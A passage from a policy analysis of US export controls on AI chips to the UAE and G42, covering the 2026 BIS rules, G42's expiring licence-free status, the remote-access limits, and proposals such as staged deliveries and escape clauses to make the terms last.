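Looser terms make more sense for partners than for China. Partners can accept inspections and bar Chinese customers in return for chips, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy treat such bargaining as one of the main purposes of export policy. Huawei also has few chips to sell them, so the United States can ask for a lot. But the bargaining works only if partners expect to keep what they are promised. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington offered Malaysia a quota, dropped it without a replacement and then required a license for nearly every local buyer.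 A Malaysian company deciding whether to pay for stricter security would have had good reason to wait for the next change.

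## How long do the terms last, and can they be made to last longer?

The terms for sending AI chips to the UAE changed twice in 2026, and G42's license-free access expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts. BIS made both changes by regulation, without publishing any finding about how well G42 had complied with its earlier terms.

### How the UAE got its chips

In May 2025, the two governments signed a framework covering a one-gigawatt data center, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year. Even with the framework, exporters needed a license for every sale.

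Commerce took six months to approve chips for G42. Just Security attributes the delay to concerns in several departments, possibly including G42's reported ties to Huawei. Commerce also reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges before authorizing the sales. No public document specified how much the UAE had to do on security or investment to get approval.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips, about a third of what G42 had wanted each year. They would fill a data center of roughly 100 megawatts, a tenth of the planned first stage. News of the first Nvidia shipments came only in May 2026, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

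While it waited, G42 offered more safeguards, announcing a plan in February 2026 to track its chips cryptographically and verify who was using them. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that this could give American policymakers "total transparency" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Helberg also called it a voluntary pilot, and G42 had said only that it intended to build it.

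The Iran war then weakened the commercial case for Emirati data centers. Just Security describes a cost model that assumes a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in construction costs (excluding computing equipment), and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

But the war strengthened the UAE's political case. The country carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Emirati officials asked the White House directly for better export status. They pointed to India, which had received better trade terms after becoming a U.S. Major Defense Partner in 2016. The UAE had held the same title since 2024.

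BIS granted the request in July 2026. It removed the UAE from two EAR country groups for chemical weapons and missile concerns and added it to the group for close partners. Emirati government agencies and the eight American companies on the UAE list can now receive some other sensitive goods without individual licenses. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 got this treatment only for AI chips, so G42 can buy Blackwell chips without a license but may still need one for the thermal cameras used to guard them.

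BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the whole rule would eliminate only about 50 license applications a year. Because there had never been much paperwork, the UAE gained mainly by avoiding delays and license conditions.

### Why did Washington agree?

BIS gave several reasons in the rule. The UAE had supported the US campaign against Iran, was America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and had invested over $1 trillion in the United States. BIS also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that it keeps an export control officer there.

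Only the last two reasons concern whether chips will stay where they should. The others are ordinary reasons to reward an ally, but they make the terms depend on the wider relationship. If Washington gave the UAE chips partly for helping in a war, a later administration that valued that help less could take them away, even if G42 had guarded its servers well.

Critics suspect that Emirati deals with a Trump family company were another reason. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, later used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token worth one dollar, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of a stablecoin holds the buyers' dollars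 and usually keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

BIS wrote in the July rule that it intends to "favorably review" license applications for chips and servers involving MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

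Public evidence shows that Tahnoon did business with the president's family while seeking chips from the president's government, but not that the business led to the rule. Emirati officials had been lobbying for chips since the Biden administration, and the war alone can explain the rule's timing.

Even if the payments had no influence, they make the terms less likely to survive a change of power, because Democrats can attack the chip rule and the family's business together. Their victory in November 2026 gives them control of the committees that could investigate. MGX's position is especially weak because, as Morgan Lewis points out, the promise to MGX isn't in the regulation's operative text. BIS could stop favoring MGX without amending it.

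### What would make G42 a US company?

April 6, 2027 is 270 days after the July rule took effect. Egan, Leiter and colleagues, in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, give the date as April 10, but the regulation itself has April 6. BIS didn't define what it means for G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by then. The phrase could mean at least three things:

| Possible test | What G42 would have to do | What Washington would gain |
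|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Register its parent company in a US state | Easier lawsuits and prosecutions |
| Headquarters | Move its top management to the United States | Executives within reach of American courts |
| Ownership | Sell most of its shares to American investors | American influence over the company's decisions |

G42 could probably register a company in Delaware within days and leave Tahnoon in control. Selling a majority stake would take much longer, and the deadline makes it harder because G42 is worth less if it may lose its chip supply in April, yet it may have to find a buyer first to keep that supply. BIS could solve this problem by promising to renew G42's status once a specified sale closes.

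EnterpriseAM reports three possible reasons for the condition. Washington may want an easy way out if problems arise, such as AI technology reaching China. It may want something to trade in wider economic talks with the UAE. Or it may want an American stake in G42, like the stake it took in Intel or its "golden share" in US Steel, which gives the government special rights over the company.

The condition may also hold Emirati officials to their own offer of American ownership, which they made in the months before the rule, according to Hindustan Times, though the other readings remain possible. The vague wording fits the bargaining explanation best, because U.S. officials can decide later how much ownership is enough. A government that mainly wanted a stake would probably have specified its size. But BIS may just have drafted the sentence badly.

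#### What happens on April 6

If BIS does nothing, G42 will need licenses again but won't lose access to chips altogether. BIS will be able to attach new security conditions to future purchases, but the chips that G42 bought license-free will stay in Abu Dhabi without them.

G42 can ask BIS to renew its status. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, and BIS has another five to notify the company, so G42 would need to apply by March 2 to be sure of an answer in time. If the request is approved, BIS only has to start the process of amending the list. Even if G42 had already become an American company, it would still need BIS to act before the deadline.

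The UAE couldn't get around the expiry by having a ministry buy chips for G42, because every end user must be on the list. The American companies' listings don't expire, so from April Microsoft and OpenAI could import chips freely to Abu Dhabi while their Emirati partner waited for licenses.

#### What the UAE would give up

The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, and its national council can advise the government but can't block an agreement. So a few members of the ruling families can accept American terms much faster than Congress can pass a law. But this also weakens them as negotiators, since they can't plausibly claim that a parliament would reject a demand. Tahnoon, who has led the Emirati push for chips, also has a personal stake in the decision, because he would lose control of G42 if Americans bought most of it.

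EnterpriseAM describes the choice as keeping a national technology company or keeping its chips. American ownership would undermine the UAE's claim that a Gulf company can be a major force in AI alongside American and Chinese ones. It could also weaken G42's pitch for "sovereign AI", because American authorities with a warrant can obtain data from US companies wherever the companies store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US status would "fatally compromise" the pitch.

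G42's customers already depend on Washington to some extent, because the service runs on American chips. But a government that accepts a risk to its future chip supply may still refuse to let American investigators access its data. One compromise would put only the most sensitive parts of G42 under American control, with their own board. To protect its sovereign AI business, G42 would also have to prevent the American-controlled parts from reading customers' data, for example by letting customers hold the encryption keys.

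In public, G42 has stressed that it already has American shareholders and promised to comply with all requirements, but it has not committed to a sale. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the company had held exploratory talks. MGX has increased its investment in a Paris data center project with Mistral, a French AI developer. Just Security describes this as a sign that Emirati investors want options outside both American and Chinese technology.

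### Did the November rule restore the limits on remote access?

Just Security criticized the July rule for removing limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in the UAE. Those limits had been conditions of export licenses that G42 no longer needed. Just Security also found no sign that the UAE had made new security commitments in return. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called such commentary inaccurate and said the safeguards would stay, according to Combs.

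Combs also mentions an assurance agreement between the two governments. If that agreement binds G42 to the old safeguards, they could have stayed in force after the license conditions lapsed. Otherwise, the safeguards depend on G42's own policy, which it can change. The public can't check which is the case without seeing the agreement's terms.

Part 744 of the EAR still applied to G42 after July, and Covington describes two restrictions that remained. Exporters still needed a license to send chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if that company was in Dubai. They also needed one if they knew G42 would train an AI model for a Chinese company for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Neither restriction clearly stopped G42 from renting chips to Alibaba for ordinary commercial work.

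The November 2026 rule closed much of this gap after 132 days. The table compares the main limits on G42:

| Limit | Licenses of November 2025 | July 10 to November 18, 2026 | From November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | None | None |
| Security and reporting | Required, but details secret | None specific to G42 in the published rule | Checks on customers, which suppliers must document |
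| Passing chips to an unlisted UAE company | License needed | License needed | License needed |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Limited by license conditions | Mainly weapons and military intelligence uses restricted | License needed above 12 million TPP |

Even if BIS is right that its 2023 rule already covered data centers used mostly by Chinese companies, G42 could have rented out thousands of chips during the middle period, though no public evidence shows that it did.

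Section 744.24, the remote access control, therefore restores part of what the UAE rule removed. Its threshold equals about 222 chips as powerful as the B300, or 0.6% of the 35,000 that Commerce approved. G42 can rent that many to Chinese companies without a license, whereas licenses for the Middle East usually barred renting to them at all. The new control also doesn't limit how many chips G42 buys or require guards and locked server rooms.

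The new limit also has a weaker legal basis than a license condition, because WilmerHale and other law firms doubt BIS's authority to impose it. If a court struck down section 744.24, G42 would return to the looser limits of July unless BIS had put G42 back under licenses.

If G42 took on Chinese customers above the threshold during the gap, it has until February 17, 2027, to get a license to keep serving them. That deadline falls seven weeks before its own status expires. G42 would have to either report customers that Washington dislikes just before asking for renewal, or hide them and risk losing the renewal if BIS found out.

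### Could Congress or a treaty make the terms last?

BIS can rewrite the UAE's terms without a vote or public comment, and some of those terms have had a fragile legal basis. According to Covington, the July rule's license requirement for the most powerful chips relied on text from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November, it had to set the UAE's terms again, and according to Holland & Knight, it kept both the license requirement and the exception for approved companies.

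Congress could put the terms in a statute, which only another statute could change. That would protect the UAE from a sudden BIS amendment, but Congress might write terms the UAE disliked. It could also make the terms hard to relax, as it did with the conditions on Turkey's F-35s. Any TPP limit in the statute would become outdated as chips improved. One set in 2019 would have treated Nvidia's V100 as a leading chip. Congress would therefore have to let BIS adjust the numbers, which would bring back some of the uncertainty.

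A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate but could be easier to end than a statute. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A treaty would give the UAE a legal claim if the United States broke its promise, but the UAE probably couldn't force an American agency to ship chips.

The 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and the UAE offers a compromise. The president negotiates such agreements and Congress reviews them before they take effect, so a later administration can't easily dismiss one as a private deal. The United States also promised the UAE terms at least as good as those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East in a similar agreement.

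The same promise for chips could be valuable to the UAE. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to seek what the UAE received, and Morgan Lewis expects BIS to use the July rule as a template. But under such a promise, each concession to Saudi Arabia would require Washington to give up more, because it would have to offer the UAE the same.

### Can the terms themselves give both sides a reason to stay?

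Fixed review dates are easier to arrange than a statute. With a good date, a partner company knows when BIS will review its record and is protected from surprises between reviews. G42's date provides little of either benefit. In Just Security's model, connecting a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took about 22 months before the war. At that pace, a data center started on the day of the July rule would be finished in May 2028, 13 months after G42's access to chips expires. Lenders would have to finance the building without knowing whether G42 could get the chips to fill it.

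An end date also only sets when a decision is due. When the suspension of the Affiliates Rule reached its end date, for example, BIS extended it. The default outcome if officials don't agree matters more than the date. G42's status ends if officials can't agree by April. If its status continued unless BIS published a reason to end it, a quarrel between Commerce and Treasury couldn't cut off the company by accident. Washington would lose some leverage, because officials who wanted to end the arrangement would have to agree on a reason.

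Staged deliveries would limit what Washington could lose from a breach. Suppose G42 bought 100,000 chips a year in quarterly batches of 25,000, and BIS released each batch only after checking the one before. A breach would put at most one unchecked batch at risk. The UAE could stage its investments too, so that a delay in chips would delay its money. This would protect the UAE if Washington broke its promise, but it would tie chip security to unrelated financial disputes.

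Once the last batch of chips arrives, G42 has less to lose by breaking the terms. New generations of chips partly solve this, since a company that wants next year's model still has a reason to comply. Staged deliveries also need public criteria, because if BIS could hold a batch for any reason, G42 would be in the same position as in 2025. BIS published such criteria in the Federal Register in its January 2026 rule for China.

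Published penalties would help with a different fear, since G42 can't currently know whether BIS would respond to a late report with a warning or by removing the company from the UAE list. BIS already publishes guidelines for civil fines, and it could add ranges for suspending deliveries, such as a maximum of 30 days for a reporting failure and at least a year for diverting chips. Ranges would make it harder for a company to calculate whether a violation is worth the penalty. They wouldn't bind BIS permanently, but a partner could at least point out when BIS had departed from them.

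Joint ownership gives Americans a stake in continued chip exports. Microsoft, which already owns part of G42, has reason to defend the company in Washington. If Americans owned 51%, they would bear about half of any loss from a cut-off. But their stake would also make Washington less willing to punish a real breach. American directors might detect violations sooner, but they would have a financial reason not to report them. If the US government itself held shares, BIS would have to enforce rules against a company whose profits helped the Treasury.

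### Rosendorff and Milner's case for an escape clause

Terms can also last longer if a government may break them temporarily in return for a penalty. B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made this argument about trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments sign these agreements without knowing how strongly industries and voters will later press for protection. If the pressure becomes too strong, a government without an escape clause may abandon the agreement. With a clause, it can raise a tariff for a while, accept the penalty and then return to the agreed terms.

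A simplified version shows why the cost has to be moderate. Let $\theta$ be the political gain from withholding chips in a given year, $L$ the loss from ending the agreement and $k$ the cost of using the escape clause. Without a clause, the government abandons the agreement whenever $\theta > L$. With one, it will suspend deliveries and later return if:

$$\theta > k \quad \text{and} \quad k < L$$

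Suppose $\theta$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and $L$ is 8. Without a clause, the government abandons the agreement in 20% of years, so the agreement has about a 33% chance of lasting five years. If $k$ is 6, the government uses the clause in 40% of years but always comes back. If $k$ is 1, it uses the clause in 90% of years, and the partner gets little from the deal. If $k$ is 9, the clause is useless because $k$ is greater than $L$, so the government would leave rather than use it.

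The clause therefore makes interruptions more common but a permanent break less likely. Accepting the penalty for using the clause also suggests that a government intends to return, because one that planned to leave for good would have little reason to accept it. World Trade Organization rules work partly this way. A member can temporarily restrict imports that seriously injure its industry, but its trading partners can seek compensation and may eventually retaliate.

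For AI chips, such a provision would be most useful in a domestic shortage. The United States and the UAE could agree that Washington may delay up to 20% of G42's deliveries for six months if American buyers are waiting. In return, the US government would pay an American cloud provider to supply the missing computing power. Replacing 7,000 chips for six months, at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour each, would cost about $123 million. That might be enough to discourage Washington from delaying deliveries routinely without making it prefer to abandon the deal.

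But Washington has little reason to accept such a clause. In a trade agreement, both governments have promised not to raise tariffs, so each gains from a limited right to raise them. BIS can already block chip exports to the UAE without owing compensation. The clause would add that obligation, so the UAE would have to offer something in return, perhaps American ownership of G42.

National security is also a poor trigger for an escape clause. Trade officials can investigate an injured industry using sales and employment figures that both sides can examine, but a US president could cite intelligence that the UAE would never see, so the clause would excuse almost any interruption. The political pressure to interrupt exports may also last. Rosendorff and Milner's argument applies best when a government expects to want the agreement again next year, but a new Congress may have decided that Gulf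 countries shouldn't have these chips at all.

Another difficulty is that AI develops quickly. A country can lower a tariff after a year and let trade resume, but G42 can't recover a year in which its competitors trained newer models. An escape clause for the partner would be even riskier. If the UAE could pay to let a Chinese company train a large model on G42's chips for six months, the company would still have the model after the permission ended.

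### Easy to suspend, hard to end

G42 could invest with more confidence if the UAE's terms could be changed only by Congress. But Congress might need six months to respond to a breach. If G42 were receiving the 100,000 chips a year it once sought, another 50,000 would arrive in that time, more than Commerce approved for the company in November 2025.

The earlier model of deterrence can show both effects. In the table below, access is again worth $10 billion, the best alternative is worth $4 billion, and the chance of detection is 40%. All the numbers are invented. $q$ is the chance that a detected breach leads to a cut-off, and $r$ is the chance that access ends whatever the partner does.

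| Who can change the terms | $q$ | $r$ | Expected value if the partner complies | Expected loss from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, for any reason | 0.5 | 0.5 | $7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Only Congress | 0.1 | 0.1 | $9.4 billion | $0.22 billion |
| BIS after a breach, otherwise only Congress | 0.5 | 0.1 | $9.4 billion | $1.08 billion |

The second arrangement reassures an honest partner more than the first does, but it also gives a dishonest partner more protection. The third does better on both counts because it separates the response to a breach from an ordinary change of policy. A partner that expects to keep its chips if it complies has more to lose by cheating.

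BIS could stop deliveries as soon as it suspected a breach, but would have to resume them after 90 days unless it published a finding of a breach. Ending the arrangement without a breach would require an act of Congress. In the example above, a mistaken suspicion would delay about 25,000 chips, which is expensive but much better for G42 than losing its status. To stop BIS from imposing one pause after another, the terms could allow only one pause a year without a finding.

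The two governments would still disagree about some findings. Washington is very unlikely to let a foreign arbitrator decide what threatens American security, but it might agree in advance on how to establish the facts. The tracking system that G42 proposed in February could give both sides chip counts and customer records to examine, provided American inspectors could test the system themselves.

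BIS could adopt all of this by regulation next month and repeal it the month after. The UAE could rely on the arrangement only if Congress wrote the limits into law or the UAE had something to withhold if BIS ignored them. The most obvious thing it could withhold is the investment it has pledged but not yet spent. That gives the UAE some protection against a broken US promise, but the UAE could also use it to resist punishment for a real breach of its own.
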